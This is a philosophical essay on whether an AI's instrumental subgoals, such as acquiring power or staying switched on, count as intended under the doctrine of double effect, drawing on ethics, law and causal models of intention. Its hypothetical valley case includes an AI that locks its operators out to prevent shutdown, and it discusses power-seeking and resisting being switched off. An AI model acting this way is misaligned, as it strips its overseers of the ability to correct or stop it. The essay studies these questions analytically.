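# Whether an AI's instrumental subgoals count as intended under the doctrine of double effect

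## What does the doctrine of double effect say, and what are an AI's instrumental subgoals?

The doctrine of double effect is the moral principle that a person may sometimes cause harm as a foreseen but unintended side effect of pursuing a good end, even though causing the same harm as a means to that end would be wrong. Catholic theologians developed the principle over several centuries. Philosophers now apply it, in religious and secular forms, to bombing in war, abortion, pain relief for dying patients and self-defence.

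Some researchers expect capable AI systems to seek electricity, money, computing power or continued operation whatever task people set them, because these things help with nearly any task. People could get hurt in the process. If the doctrine of double effect is sound, it matters a good deal whether an AI would be causing that hurt as a means or as a side effect, which depends on what the AI intends.

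### Aquinas and the four conditions

Histories of the doctrine usually start with the thirteenth-century theologian Thomas Aquinas and an article of his *Summa Theologica*, *Whether it is lawful to kill a man in self-defense?* Augustine had denied that a private person may kill to save his own life. Aquinas answered that a single act can have two effects, only one of which the agent intends. Someone who fights off an attacker intends to stay alive, and the attacker's death is "beside the intention". Because an act gets its moral character from what the agent intends, the defender does nothing unlawful, provided he uses no more force than the defence requires. A private person still may not intend to kill. Only people with public authority, such as soldiers, may do that, and only for the public good.

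How much the passage permits depends on what Aquinas meant by "intend". The Jesuit theologian Joseph Mangan, in *An Historical Analysis of the Principle of Double Effect* (1949), describes a long dispute over the word. Vicente Alonso, in a 1937 dissertation, took it to cover only the final end of an act. On that reading, the defender may choose the attacker's death as a means to safety, so long as he does not want it for its own sake, and the passage does not contain the modern doctrine. Mangan thinks it more reasonable to read Aquinas as holding that people intend their means as well as their ends. Cardinal Cajetan had already read him that way in the early sixteenth century. He gave the example of a doctor, who intends the patient's health and the medicine or diet that will restore it, but not the weakness that follows from the treatment. The dispute matters for AI because a subgoal is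 a means. If intention covered only final ends, no AI could intend a subgoal, and the doctrine would not apply to subgoals.

Mangan's own wording of the principle is one of two traditional formulations that the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Doctrine of Double Effect* reproduces. In plain words, a person may do something that he expects to have a good effect and a bad one if four conditions hold together:

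1. The act is good in itself, or at least neutral.
2. The agent intends the good effect and does not intend the bad one.
3. The good effect does not come about by means of the bad one.
4. The agent has a serious enough reason for letting the bad effect happen.

Mangan applies these conditions to self-defence. Preserving one's life is natural, so the act is not wrong in itself, and the defender's goal is to survive. The defender does not will the attacker's death as a means of surviving, though Alonso disputed this point. Saving a life is a serious enough reason to use measured force. Mangan distinguishes the second and third conditions, which can look identical. The second rules out harm as the agent's ultimate end, and the third rules it out as a means to that end. Nearly all modern arguments are about harm as a means, since few people defend harming the innocent for its own sake.

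Philosophers call the fourth requirement the proportionality condition. It is looser than the other three. Mangan quotes a seventeenth-century treatise from Salamanca that requires a weightier reason when the harm is greater or more certain, when the act is closer to it, and when fewer chances remain to prevent it afterwards. The Stanford Encyclopedia adds that a plausible version of the doctrine also requires agents to look for less harmful alternatives. It cites Michael Walzer's argument that people who foresee harming others must accept extra risk, or give up some of the benefit, to keep that harm small.

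The standard illustration is a pair of wartime cases. McMahan (1994), in *Revising the Doctrine of Double Effect*, describes a terror bomber, who bombs a city so that the enemy government will surrender for fear of further slaughter, and a tactical bomber, who bombs a military facility knowing that some civilians nearby will die. Even if each kills the same number of civilians with the same certainty, most people who accept the doctrine condemn the terror bomber but think the tactical bomber's act permissible, provided that the military gain is great enough to justify the deaths. The terror bomber's plan depends on the deaths, whereas the tactical bomber's would succeed even if every civilian near the facility escaped.

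The philosopher Philippa Foot (1967), in *The Problem of Abortion and the Doctrine of the Double Effect*, makes the same contrast with a runaway tram and a judge. The tram driver steers away from five men towards one. If that man survives by clinging to the tunnel wall, the driver does not jump down and kill him with a crowbar. But if a judge means to calm a violent mob by hanging an innocent man and the hanging fails, he has to find another way to kill him. In Foot's terms, people directly intend whatever they aim at, either as an end or as a means, even if they regret the means, as when a society confines dangerous people for its own safety. She borrows Jeremy Bentham's phrase "oblique intention" for consequences that an agent foresees but does not aim at. Lawyers still use the phrase for outcomes an agent foresaw as virtually certain.

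These definitions do not settle how narrowly to describe what someone aims at. McMahan reports Jonathan Bennett's objection that the terror bomber needs the civilians only to look dead until the surrender. Philosophers call this difficulty the closeness problem.

### Absolute and weighted versions

In traditional Catholic use, the ban on harmful means is absolute. No good, however large, justifies intending the death of an innocent person, and the proportionality condition applies only when the harm is a side effect. Many secular philosophers hold a weaker version. McMahan states it as a stronger presumption against intentionally harming innocent people than against an otherwise comparable act that does the same harm as a foreseen side effect. Warren Quinn, whose theory McMahan sets out to repair, similarly requires a stronger case to justify the more objectionable kind of harming. On this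 weaker version, a large enough good could justify an intended harm, but it would have to be larger than the good needed to justify the same harm as a side effect.

Foot gives an example that makes the absolute version hard to accept. A fat man is stuck in the mouth of a cave, trapping a party of cavers behind him as floodwater rises. They have one stick of dynamite. His head is inside the cave, so he will drown with the others if they do nothing. The absolute rule forbids them to blast him out, so everyone dies, including the man the rule is meant to protect. Foot rightly considers this a serious objection to an exceptionless ban. The objection does not apply to the weighted version, which can allow the explosion because the man loses so little by it.

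The implications of finding that an AI intended a harm depend on the version of the doctrine. If an AI intended a grave harm to innocent people, the absolute version would forbid the act regardless of its benefits, whereas under the weighted version, whether the act was permissible would also depend on how much good the harm achieved. Neither version forbids intending a means as such. Even a harm chosen as a means can be permissible, as the Stanford Encyclopedia shows with the examples of surgeons who intend amputations and dentists who prod sore teeth to find out where it hurts. An AI's subgoal of acquiring electricity does not, taken alone, harm anyone.

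### Two common misreadings

The doctrine of double effect holds that whether an agent aims at a harm sometimes affects whether the act is permissible. It does not excuse every harm that the agent merely foresaw, though people sometimes read it that way. In the Stanford Encyclopedia's example, a doctor treats the pain of kidney stones with a lethal dose of morphine. Even if the doctor aims only to relieve the pain, the act is indefensible, because kidney stones do not warrant a death. Foot compares merchants who sell cooking oil they know to be poisonous with unemployed gravediggers who pass the same oil around to drum up business. Only the gravediggers intend the deaths, but Foot regards both groups as murderers and adds that a supporter of double effect need not find the merchants any less wicked.

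The doctrine is also easy to confuse with the distinction between doing harm and allowing it. Foot, who once found the arguments for double effect conclusive, came to think that much of its appeal rests on that confusion. The two distinctions are independent. Someone who lets a beggar starve so that medical researchers can use his body aims at a death that he only allows, while the tram driver kills the man on the side track without aiming at his death.

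Foot then looks for a case in which the two distinctions lead to different verdicts. A hospital can save five patients by manufacturing a gas, but the process releases lethal fumes into the room of a sixth patient who cannot be moved. The sixth patient's death helps no one, so it counts as a side effect. Foot still thinks the hospital may not go ahead, because she takes the duty not to injure people to be stricter than the duty to help them. She concludes that intention plays only a subsidiary part in such cases. A defender of the doctrine can fairly reply that double effect is not the whole of morality, and that the hospital may be breaking some other rule. But if so, showing that a harm is a side effect removes only one objection to an act, and any others still apply.

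### Instrumental and convergent subgoals

An instrumental subgoal is something an agent pursues because it serves a further goal. Steve Omohundro, in *AGI-08 Talk* (2009), the transcript of a March 2008 lecture, explained the idea with a robot whose only goal is to play chess. The robot can't play if it is switched off, so it will act to stay on. More energy and matter would let it play better, so it will try to get them. Omohundro later condensed the reasoning into conditionals in *The Basic AI Drives in One Sentence* (2016): if the goal is good chess, and more resources make for better chess, then try to get more resources. The same conditional holds for almost any other goal.

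The philosopher Nick Bostrom, in *The Superintelligent Will* (2012), named this pattern "instrumental convergence". A convergent subgoal is one that would raise the chance of success across a wide range of final goals and situations. Bostrom's candidates include self-preservation, keeping one's final goals unchanged, better reasoning, better technology and more resources. An AI built only to calculate the digits of pi would have reason to pursue most of these. Omohundro calls such tendencies "drives", and *Rational Agents Have Universal Drives* (2013) explains that a system will act on them unless something explicitly contradicts them. Bostrom dislikes the word because it suggests the kind of urge people feel. He points out that nobody has a drive to file a tax return, though filing one helps with most of what people want to do. The subgoals that worry researchers most are called "power-seeking",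 which means gaining or keeping resources, influence or freedom from interference.

David Thorstad, in *Instrumental convergence and power-seeking* (2026), notes that Bostrom's thesis conflates two claims, that certain things would help agents reach their goals and that agents will therefore pursue them. The second does not follow from the first. Money would serve many of Thorstad's own goals, but he would not rob a bank even if he could get away with it, because he also cares about fairness, the law and other people. He argues that the leading arguments fail to show that AI systems would pursue power to a catastrophic degree. Double effect concerns what an agent does and what it aims at in doing it, so a subgoal raises a problem about intention only once an AI adopts it.

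Omohundro and Bostrom were predicting behaviour and did not classify the resulting harms as means or side effects, and their examples could be read as either. Omohundro says of a system gathering resources that "you do not particularly a priori care about who you hurt", which sounds like a description of side effects. Bostrom adds that an AI could have reason to eliminate potential threats to itself, which might include human beings. Harm of this kind is much closer to being a means.

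### The valley case

An imaginary case with three variants connects the doctrine to instrumental subgoals. A company has put an AI in charge of a data centre at the head of a valley, with the goal of finishing a long computation. The AI works out that it will run short of electricity before it finishes, so it adopts the subgoal of getting more, as it would for almost any other large computation. A town lies further down the valley, and the AI's goal places no value on harming or sparing the people there.

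In the pollution variant, the AI builds a generator and correctly predicts that the smoke will drift over the town and make people ill. The computation would still finish if the wind carried the smoke away from the town.

In the diversion variant, the AI takes over the valley's only power line, which supplies the town. The houses go cold, and people who rely on medical equipment at home are in danger. The cold houses are of no use to the AI, but it needs the current that was heating them, and it can't have that current while the town is using it.

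In the shutdown variant, the company's operators notice how much power the data centre is drawing and decide to stop the computation. The AI cancels their access to the controls before they can. The operators can no longer stop a machine they are responsible for, and neither can the people in the valley who depend on them to do it. If the operators had kept their access, the AI's plan would have failed.

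Asking whether the AI "intended it" in any of these variants mixes up three questions. The first is whether the AI intends the subgoal, meaning the extra electricity or the lockout. The second is whether it intends the harm. It could intend the subgoal without intending the harm, just as Cajetan's doctor intends the medicine but not the weakness that comes with it. The third is what follows for whether the action is permissible. This needs a separate answer because a harm the AI does not intend may still be far too great for a finished computation to justify.

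## Does an agent intend every means it adopts?

Philosophers of action generally hold that an agent intends every means it adopts. In adopting a means, the agent settles, for a reason, on bringing something about. Two influential accounts of intention explain why this is enough for the agent to intend it. Both also allow that an agent can expect an outcome without intending it, a distinction the doctrine of double effect requires.

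### Anscombe's question "Why?"

Elizabeth Anscombe, in *Intention* (second edition, 1963), identifies intentional actions as the ones to which a certain sense of the question "Why?" applies. Speaks (2004), in *A guide to Anscombe's Intention, §§1-31*, distinguishes this sense, a request for the person's reason, from requests for evidence or a cause. If a man suddenly leaves a lecture, "He needed more coffee" gives his reason. If someone announces that the cafeteria is serving chips, "Why?" may be a request for evidence, and if the lights go out, it is a request for a cause, such as a blown fuse. Anscombe's question does not apply when people don't know that they are doing the thing, or when the movement is involuntary, like a knee jerking under a doctor's hammer.

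An answer to "Why?" often redescribes the same action. In Anscombe's example, a man moves his arm up and down because he is pumping water, and he is pumping water because he is replenishing a house's supply. The Routledge Encyclopedia of Philosophy explains that a series of such questions puts the descriptions of an action in order, and that the answers may refer to the future. Anscombe holds that each description in the series gives an intention of the action as the previous one described it. If the water is poisoned and the man wants the people in the house dead, poisoning them belongs in the series, and so does everything he does in order to poison them.

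Suppose instead that he knows about the poison but is only doing his job. Someone asks why he is poisoning the household, and he says he didn't care about that. Anscombe points out that this gives no reason for poisoning anyone, so it is not the kind of answer she is asking for. The poisoning is therefore not part of the series, even though he knew about it.

The pollution variant of the valley case works the same way. The AI burns fuel to run the generator, runs the generator to get electricity, and wants the electricity to finish its computation. It has no such reason for making the town ill. Anscombe also thinks people know what they are intentionally doing without observing themselves, and it is doubtful whether an AI has knowledge like that. But anyone who understood the AI's plan could still write out its series of reasons, which would include getting electricity.

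### Bratman's three marks

In *Intention, Plans, and Practical Reason*, Michael Bratman (1987) treats intentions as parts of larger plans that agents fill in as they go. He wrote in an earlier paper, *Two Faces of Intention*, that "We are planning creatures," meaning that people often decide in advance what to do and then let that decision guide their later actions.

Peet (2023), in *Contrastive Intentions*, takes three marks of intention from Bratman's book. An agent that intends something faces the problem of how to achieve it. The intention rules out conflicting options for as long as the agent keeps it. It also usually leads the agent to work toward what it intends, which may mean adjusting its efforts when they go wrong.

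Peet applies the marks to the case of Ben. A billionaire offers Ben $3,000,000 to pump poisonous gas into a house, and Ben starts pumping and then discovers a family inside. He doesn't want to kill anyone, but he won't be paid if he stops, so he carries on and the family dies. Ben never has to work out how to kill them. If he found a way to fill the house with gas and let them live, he could use it without giving up any of his plans. He also makes no effort to ensure that they die.

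In the pollution variant, the electricity has all three marks. Once the AI has decided to get more current, it has to work out what sort of generator to build, where to put it and what fuel to burn. It can't consistently also plan to sell the fuel, or accept a maintenance schedule that would leave the generator idle when the computation needs power. If the output drops, the AI will look for the fault, and if it can't repair it, it will look for another supply.

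The smoke over the town has none of these marks of intention. The AI doesn't need to work out how to get smoke to the houses. It can switch to a cleaner fuel if one is cheaper, and it won't move the chimney to keep the smoke over the town if the wind changes. Its plan would still work if everyone in the town left for the month.

An agent can think carefully about a harm without making it a means. The Information Philosopher's *Double Effect* reproduces a passage in which Bratman's version of the tactical bomber worries a great deal about the children he will kill before he decides to go ahead, but he treats their deaths only as a reason against the raid. An AI could likewise forecast the town's hospital admissions precisely without intending the illness.

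### Means that the agent regrets

An agent can hate a means and still intend it. Foot made this point about societies that confine dangerous people, and English courts have reached the same view. Ashton (2021), in *Definitions of intent suitable for algorithms*, cites a 1960 case in which a man bribed a mayor to try to expose corruption. His plan required a bribe, even if he disapproved of bribery. The court held that he had intended to corrupt a public official, whatever his ultimate purpose.

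This is because a reluctant agent still shows Bratman's marks of intention. It has to work out how to bring the means about, avoid options that would interfere with the means, and try again if the attempt fails. Regret may make the agent keener to find a substitute, but until it finds one, it is still pursuing the original means.

The family's deaths are a side effect because they did nothing to earn Ben the money, not because he was reluctant. They would still be a side effect if he had pumped without a thought for the family. This makes the question easier to answer for machines, because nobody has to find out whether an AI can feel regret before asking what it intends. Ward, MacDermott and colleagues (2024), in *The Reasons that Agents Act*, reach the same result with a formal definition of intention, under which a robot sent to fetch coffee intends every necessary step, including resisting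 attempts to switch it off.

### From useful to adopted

The discussion above is about means that an agent has actually adopted. Arguments about convergent subgoals often establish only that resources or continued operation would be useful to an agent.

The philosopher J. Dmitri Gallow, in *Instrumental Convergence?*, draws much the same distinction as Thorstad between what would be useful to an agent and what it will pursue. An agent may not pursue something useful because it would have to give up other things it values, or because it might fail. Being a billionaire might help Gallow get what he wants, but he is not at all likely to try to become one, because he cares more about the time it would take than about the wealth, and he might fail anyway. Similarly, an AI whose only goal is to deliver a quart of milk as soon as possible would be foolish to stockpile resources first, because that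 would delay the delivery. Gallow complains that the word "incentivised" blurs the distinction. People show that an AI would benefit from something, say that it is therefore "incentivised" to get it, and conclude that it will try.

Gallow then imagines drawing an agent's desires at random from all possible desires, and works out which choices those desires would tend to favour. He finds a bias towards choices that leave less to chance, preserve the agent's present desires, or give it more choices later. He finds no such bias towards survival or acquiring resources.

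Thorstad's doubts about catastrophic power-seeking concern how much power an agent would pursue, and the amount also matters for intention. If the AI in the valley sets out to get two more megawatts, it intends to get that amount. It doesn't follow that it intends to take a thousand, even if a thousand might be more useful.

Tarsney (2025), in *Will artificial agents pursue power by default?*, is more sympathetic to the idea that power is a convergent goal. He models agents as choosing paths through a decision tree to maximise expected utility, and counts a goal as convergent if an agent with randomly generated final goals would be more likely than not to pursue it. Power qualifies on several definitions, to differing degrees. But he also proves that no convergent goal can rank all the options an agent might face. In many situations, we can't tell which option offers more power without knowing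 the agent's final goals. The prediction that an agent will pursue power is more useful when the agent has a good chance of getting absolute or near-absolute power.

These disagreements about how common power-seeking will be bear on how often the problem of intention will arise, but they don't settle what any particular AI intends. Whether an AI intends to get more electricity depends on whether it has adopted that subgoal, not on how useful the electricity would be or how many other possible agents would seek it.

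An AI can even gain something useful without intending to. Suppose the generator in the pollution variant makes the data centre independent of the public grid and so harder for outsiders to switch off, which would help with almost any goal. If the AI built the generator only for its electricity, and would have built the same one without this advantage, the added security is a welcome side effect. It becomes a means once the AI starts to rely on it, for instance by choosing a larger generator so that nobody can cut off the supply.

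### Conditional plans, ends and habits

An AI's intentions are harder to identify when its plan is conditional. In the shutdown variant, the AI may have already decided, before the operators do anything, to cancel their access if they try to stop the computation. Ashton calls this "ulterior intent". An agent has it if it can foresee a situation in which it would intend the result and is already committed to acting if that situation arises, whether or not it thinks the situation is likely.

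Bratman's marks of intention support this view. An AI with such a commitment will keep the passwords it would need and refuse a software update that would remove them. An AI that considered a lockout while comparing plans but left it out will do neither. In *Holloway v. United States* (1999), the US Supreme Court rejected a carjacker's defence that he had meant to harm drivers only if they refused to hand over their keys. Ashton sees an awkward implication in the English law of attempts, under which an AI deployed with a commitment to commit a crime in certain circumstances might already be committing one.

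An agent may also come to value power for its own sake. Thorstad recounts an experiment in which researchers trained an agent to open chests with keys. The agent came to value collecting keys as well as opening chests, and where keys were plentiful, it gathered them and ignored the chests. Collecting keys was no longer just a means to opening chests, but the agent still aimed at it, since direct intention covers ends as well as means. An AI that came to value electricity in this way would still intend to get it, and would probably go on collecting it after the computation had finished. Thorstad doubts that systems trained on text from nearly every area of human knowledge would make such a crude mistake.

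Habits are the least clear case. Training might reward a system for stockpiling so consistently that it carries on even where the stockpile serves no purpose. Then the only true answer to "Why?" may be that training reinforced the behaviour, and the stockpiling would not be a means to anything. Other learned routines may still involve planning. "Model-free" systems learn by trial and error which actions pay off, without building a model of the world in which to look ahead. Ashton argues that they still plan implicitly, because the rewards they expect carry information about how desirable later states will be. Bratman's marks suggest a rough check: a system is pursuing resources if it finds another route to them when the usual one is blocked, but probably isn't if it just repeats the old movements. Ashton also doubts that a system early in learning intends the results of its actions, since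 it is trying things to find out what happens.

### The wider concept in English law

Lawyers sometimes use a wider concept of intention than Bratman's. In *Regina v. Woollin* (1998), a House of Lords case, a man had lost his temper and thrown his three-month-old son onto a hard surface, fracturing the boy's skull and killing him. Prosecutors accepted that he had not wanted to kill or seriously injure the child. The trial judge told the jury they could find the necessary intention if the father had realised there was a "substantial risk" of serious injury, and they convicted him of murder.

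The Lords, then the country's highest court, substituted a manslaughter conviction. They held that referring to a substantial risk had blurred the line between intention and recklessness. They endorsed a stricter test from an earlier case, under which jurors may not find intention unless death or serious injury was virtually certain to result and the defendant realised this. Lord Steyn said the effect of that test is that "a result foreseen as virtually certain is an intended result." But the direction only covers when jurors may not find intention, which leaves some doubt about whether they must find it once the test is met. Lord Steyn also cautioned that "intent" need not mean precisely the same thing throughout the criminal law.

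The meaning of "intend" may soon matter more in England. The Law Commission's *Homicide Offences* (June 2026) proposed splitting murder into two offences, one for killers who intended death and one for those who intended only serious injury, and keeping the mandatory life sentence for the first.

Ashton uses the law as a guide to what a definition of intention for algorithms would have to look like. An early list of twelve requirements later became a list of seven:

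1. An agent intends only results that it foresees its actions causing.
2. It must foresee a directly intended result as possible, but the result need not be likely. An assassin who attempts a very long shot still intends to hit the target.
3. What counts is the agent's own view of what will happen and why, even if that view is mistaken.
4. Whether the agent intended a result does not depend on whether it succeeded.
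5. If an agent directly intends a final result, it also directly intends the intermediate results necessary for it. Ashton calls this means-end consistency.
6. An agent can obliquely intend a side effect, provided that the side effect was extremely likely.
7. An agent intends the results of its future actions only if it is committed to taking those actions.

Means-end consistency agrees with Anscombe and Bratman, but "necessary" should be read as necessary to the plan the agent chose. The AI in the pollution variant planned to use the generator, which made it necessary in this sense, although the AI could have found electricity in some other way. If a means had to be strictly necessary for the end, an agent could escape the charge of intending it simply by having had an alternative.

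The law differs from the narrower concept in its requirement about side effects. In a standard example, someone puts a bomb on an aircraft to collect the insurance. The bomber does not need the passengers to die but knows that their deaths are virtually certain if the bomb goes off. Ashton adds that this is still oblique intention even if the bomb is unreliable, because the deaths are almost certain if the plan succeeds. There is an exception for people whose purpose is to prevent the harm, such as a father who throws his child from a burning house, knowing that the fall will cause serious injury, because the child will otherwise die in the fire.

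Ashton thinks oblique intention is especially important for algorithms, which seem more likely to do harm while pursuing something else than to aim at it. In *Extending counterfactual accounts of intent to include oblique intent* (2021), Ashton warns that a narrow definition can class unacceptable outcomes as unintended side effects. A definition that includes oblique intent is also more practical because it can be applied without knowing the algorithm's utility function. In *The Phantom Agent* (2026), Gervais and Nay defend a functional understanding of legal intent for AI because the law has always used the concept partly to allocate blame and manage risk, not just to report what goes on in someone's mind. If they are right, courts could have good reasons to say that an AI intended its pollution without showing that the pollution played any part in its plan.

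There is also a philosophical argument for the wider concept, based on two plausible principles that Peet sets out. People who seriously consider a consequence of an act and go ahead anyway decide on the act and the consequence together, and rational people intend what they decide to do. It follows that Ben intends to kill the family. According to Peet, Bratman accepts that decisions cover whole scenarios, but holds that people leave a consequence out of their intentions when intending it would conflict with a policy of theirs, such as not killing innocents. Oddly, this reply implies that nothing would keep the illness out of the valley AI's intentions, because that AI has no policy against harming the town, while a more scrupulous AI that built the same generator would not intend the illness.

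Peet's solution is that people intend one thing rather than another. Ben intends to kill the family rather than stop pumping, but he doesn't intend to kill them rather than let them live. Similarly, the AI would intend to make the town ill rather than leave its computation unfinished, but not rather than leave the town healthy. On this view, the smoke and the electricity still differ, even though the AI chose both.

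The doctrine of double effect depends on that difference. If agents intend whatever they foresee as virtually certain, then the AI that is sure about the smoke intends it, and the tactical bomber who is sure that civilians will die intends their deaths. Only harms that an agent thought less than certain would count as side effects, and the doctrine would be a rule about probability. The law can keep the narrower concept of intention and still punish people for what they knowingly cause. The Model Penal Code, on which many American states have drawn, separates acting "purposely", with the result as one's conscious object, from acting "knowingly", with practical certainty that the result will follow. Double effect draws its line in the same place. On the narrower concept, the AI in the pollution variant intends to get the electricity but not to make the town ill.

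## How do causal models define what an artificial agent intends?

Bratman's marks of intention depend on what an agent would do if circumstances changed, such as whether the AI in the valley would look for another fuel if the first ran out. Computer scientists have turned such questions into calculations. They model what an agent's decision affects and how much the agent values the results, then work out whether the agent would still have a reason to act if one of those results were certain to happen anyway.

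Researchers have not agreed on a formal definition of intention, which *Towards Responsible AI* (2025), a thesis on autonomous systems, treats as an open problem. It cites two textbook authors who called the attempt "the road to hell". Logicians have particular trouble with side effects. *Hyperintensional Intention* (2025) argues that a logic of intention goes wrong if it implies that people intend whatever they know to be equivalent to something they intend. If an AI intends to run a generator to finish a computation, and knows that smoke will reach a town if and only if the generator runs, such a logic implies that the AI also intends the smoke. A causal model can separate the two because it records that the computation gets finished by running the generator, not by the smoke.

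### What goes into the model

A causal influence model is a diagram of a decision and its effects, with equations attached. *Agent Incentives* (Everitt, Carey and colleagues, 2021) sets out a version that later work on intention has used. The diagram has nodes for the agent's decision, for relevant events, and for the agent's utility, a number that measures how much the agent values the result. An arrow from one node to another means that the first directly affects the second. Each event has an equation that gives its value from the values of the nodes pointing to it. The decision has no equation until the agent picks a policy, which is a rule for choosing an act based on what the agent can observe. Chance events, such as the weather, have probabilities, and the agent picks the policy with the highest expected utility, which is the average utility weighted by those probabilities.

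A few equations describe the pollution variant of the valley case. If the AI builds the generator, it has electricity, and smoke reaches the town. If it has electricity, the computation finishes. Finishing is worth 10 to the AI and building subtracts 1, so building yields 9 and doing nothing yields 0. No arrow leads out of the smoke, because nothing the AI values depends on it.

The equations also allow an imaginary experiment called an intervention, which replaces the equation for one variable with a fixed value and leaves the other equations unchanged. Fixing the electricity at "yes", for instance, gives the AI current whether or not it builds anything. If it then does nothing, the computation finishes and the air stays clean.

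### Holding an outcome fixed

Halpern and Kleiman-Weiner (2018), in *Towards Formal Definitions of Blameworthiness, Intention, and Moral Responsibility*, start from a simple idea. An agent acts for the sake of an outcome if it would not have bothered to act had the act made no difference to that outcome. In its simplest form, their test has four steps:

1. Work out what value the outcome takes under the act that the agent chose.
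2. Hold the outcome at that value.
3. Replace the act with a reference action, such as doing nothing, and let everything else follow from the reference action.
4. Compare the two. If the reference action now does at least as well as the original act did, the agent was acting to affect that outcome.

Written as an inequality, the condition is:

EU(act) ≤ EU(reference action, with the outcome held as the act would leave it)

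where EU stands for expected utility. In the pollution variant, the left-hand side is 9. If the electricity is held fixed and the AI does nothing, the computation finishes at no cost, which yields 10. Since 10 is at least 9, the AI intends to have the electricity. Holding the finished computation fixed also yields 10, so the AI intends to finish as well. If the smoke is held fixed instead, doing nothing leaves the AI with a smoky town and no electricity, which yields 0. The AI does not intend the smoke.

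The shutdown variant works like the electricity case. In this variant, the AI already has enough electricity, but the operators will stop the computation if they can. Doing nothing yields a utility of 0. Cancelling the operators' access reduces the utility by 1 but lets the computation finish, for a total of 9. If the operators had no access whatever the AI did, doing nothing would yield 10. The AI intends the lockout because guaranteeing it in this way removes the AI's reason to cancel their access.

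*Extending counterfactual accounts of intent to include oblique intent* applies the same test to the man who bombs his own plane for the insurance. The payout is worth 100 to him, an afternoon's shopping is worth 1, and the deaths are worth k, a negative number. Bombing the plane yields 100 + k. If the payout were certain anyway, shopping would yield 101, so he intends the payout. If the deaths were certain anyway, shopping would yield only 1 + k, which is less than 100 + k whatever the value of k, so he does not intend the deaths.

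Ashton also objects that the test requires assigning the bomber a utility in an impossible world, one where the insurer pays out although no plane has exploded. The valley AI raises the same problem, since the test requires a utility for a world where it finishes its computation without electricity. The objection is weaker against a causal influence model, where utility depends only on the nodes that point to it. If the AI cares only about finishing and its own costs, the model already determines its utility in that world.

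The idea goes back to a psychological model in *Inference of Intention and Permissibility in Moral Decision Making* (Kleiman-Weiner, Gerstenberg and colleagues, 2015). The model removed nodes from a diagram instead of holding them fixed, and counted as intended the smallest set whose removal would change the agent's best policy. The researchers then gave 100 people eleven versions of the trolley problem and asked whether a man called Hank had thrown the switch in order to kill those on the side track. The model's predictions correlated with the answers at 0.97. This supports the distinction between means and side effects less than it seems to, because all eleven versions had the same layout of tracks, and only the number of people and their relationship to Hank varied. The experiment mostly tested how people infer what someone wants. The researchers relied on earlier studies for the contrast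 between harm as a means and harm as a side effect.

### Acting for more than one reason

The four-step test fails when an agent has several reasons. Halpern and Kleiman-Weiner show this with Louis, who plants a bomb at the table where his cousin Rufus is about to have lunch with Sibella. Rufus stands between Louis and an inheritance, so his death has a utility of 100 for Louis. Sibella's death has a utility of 0, and going to jail would lower Louis's utility by 200. If Louis thinks planting the bomb carries a 10 per cent chance of jail, its expected utility is 80. If Rufus were going to die anyway, Louis would get 100 by staying at home, so he would not plant the bomb. If only Sibella were going to die anyway, staying at home would give him 0, so he would still plant it. He therefore intends to kill Rufus but not Sibella, as one would expect.

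In a second version, Louis wants both Rufus and Sibella dead and values each death at 50. Planting the bomb is still worth 80. If we hold Rufus's death fixed, staying at home is worth only 50, so Louis still has a reason to plant the bomb, which is to kill Sibella. Holding her death fixed gives the same result. The simple test therefore implies, absurdly, that he intends neither death.

Halpern and Kleiman-Weiner solve this by letting an outcome pass the test as part of a larger set. If both deaths are held fixed, staying at home is worth 100, so the pair passes. They add a minimality condition, under which no smaller part of the set may pass. Otherwise, any side effect could count as intended if it were added to a set that already passes. In the valley, electricity and smoke pass together, but electricity also passes alone, so the AI does not intend the smoke.

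The two conditions also distinguish an AI that tolerates the smoke from one that wants it. Suppose the smoke is worth 2 to the AI, which makes building the generator worth 11. Holding the electricity fixed makes not building worth only 10, so the AI still has a reason to build. Holding both the electricity and the smoke fixed makes not building worth 12, which removes that reason. The AI therefore intends to make smoke as well as to get electricity. If the smoke were worth only 0.5, building would be worth 9.5, and holding the electricity fixed would be enough to remove the reason to build, so the smoke would be a welcome side effect. This seems right, since an AI that already had electricity would lose 1 by building the generator and gain only 0.5 from the smoke.

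### Compared with what?

The choice of reference action can change which outcomes count as intended. Halpern and Kleiman-Weiner give the example of Daniel, a philanthropist who values each school and clinic he supports at 1. One programme supports five schools and four clinics, and another supports two schools and five clinics. Either costs him 1 in overheads, so he picks the first, with a net value of 8, over the second, with a net value of 6.

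Daniel seems to intend to support both schools and clinics, but the test's result depends on the reference actions. Suppose they include the second programme. If the five schools are held fixed, switching to that programme gives him five schools and five clinics, worth 9 after overheads. The schools pass the test alone, so the minimality condition excludes the clinics, and Daniel apparently intends to support only schools. If the only reference action is doing nothing, holding the schools fixed yields 5, holding the clinics fixed yields 4, and holding both fixed yields 9. Only the pair passes, so Daniel intends both.

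Halpern and Kleiman-Weiner leave open the choice of reference actions, the alternatives with which an agent's action is compared. They suggest that doing nothing is often a natural choice, and that whatever society regards as the moral choice should also be included. In one of their cases, someone saves George instead of Tom and Jim, because saving those two would ruin a nice new pair of shoes. Comparing this with doing nothing shows only an intention to save George. The intention to protect the shoes appears only when saving Tom and Jim is one of the reference actions.

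The same method can identify an AI's reasons for choosing a harmful option over a harmless one. Suppose the valley AI could have built a clean generator at a cost of 3, which would have been worth 7. Compared with that option, the AI intends to save money, since a clean generator at the price of the dirty one would have been just as good. It does not intend to get electricity, which it would have had either way. It also does not intend the smoke, because even if smoke were certain anyway, the clean generator would still be worth only 7, against 9 for the dirty one. The AI therefore made people ill to save 2 units, which counts heavily against it under the proportionality condition, but their illness was not a means.

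This resembles Peet's view that people intend one thing rather than another. It also means that the question of whether the AI intends to get electricity is incomplete without a reference action. To find out whether an AI intends a subgoal, we have to choose a reference action that would not achieve it.

Halpern and Kleiman-Weiner accept that people may disagree about the right model. The choice of variables also matters. In a trolley case where the track loops back, whether the agent intends a man's death depends on whether the model separates his death from the trolley's hitting him. *Goal-Directedness is in the Eye of the Beholder* (2025) draws a more sceptical conclusion from such choices, arguing that what it means for an agent to intend something, such as cutting off administrators' access to a machine, is "up for negotiation". That is too sceptical for the simple valley cases. Once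 the model and the reference action are chosen, they determine whether the agent intends the outcome, and for the lockout the obvious reference action is to leave the operators' access alone.

### The sleeping viewer

So far the test identifies which variables an agent acts to affect, but not which values of those variables the agent intends. Halpern and Kleiman-Weiner describe a doctor who removes part of a cancer patient's lung, knowing that the operation may be fatal. The doctor acts to affect whether the patient lives, but does not intend the patient to die. They therefore add that an agent intends to bring about a value of a variable only if the agent thinks that value is possible and no other possible value would be better for the agent.

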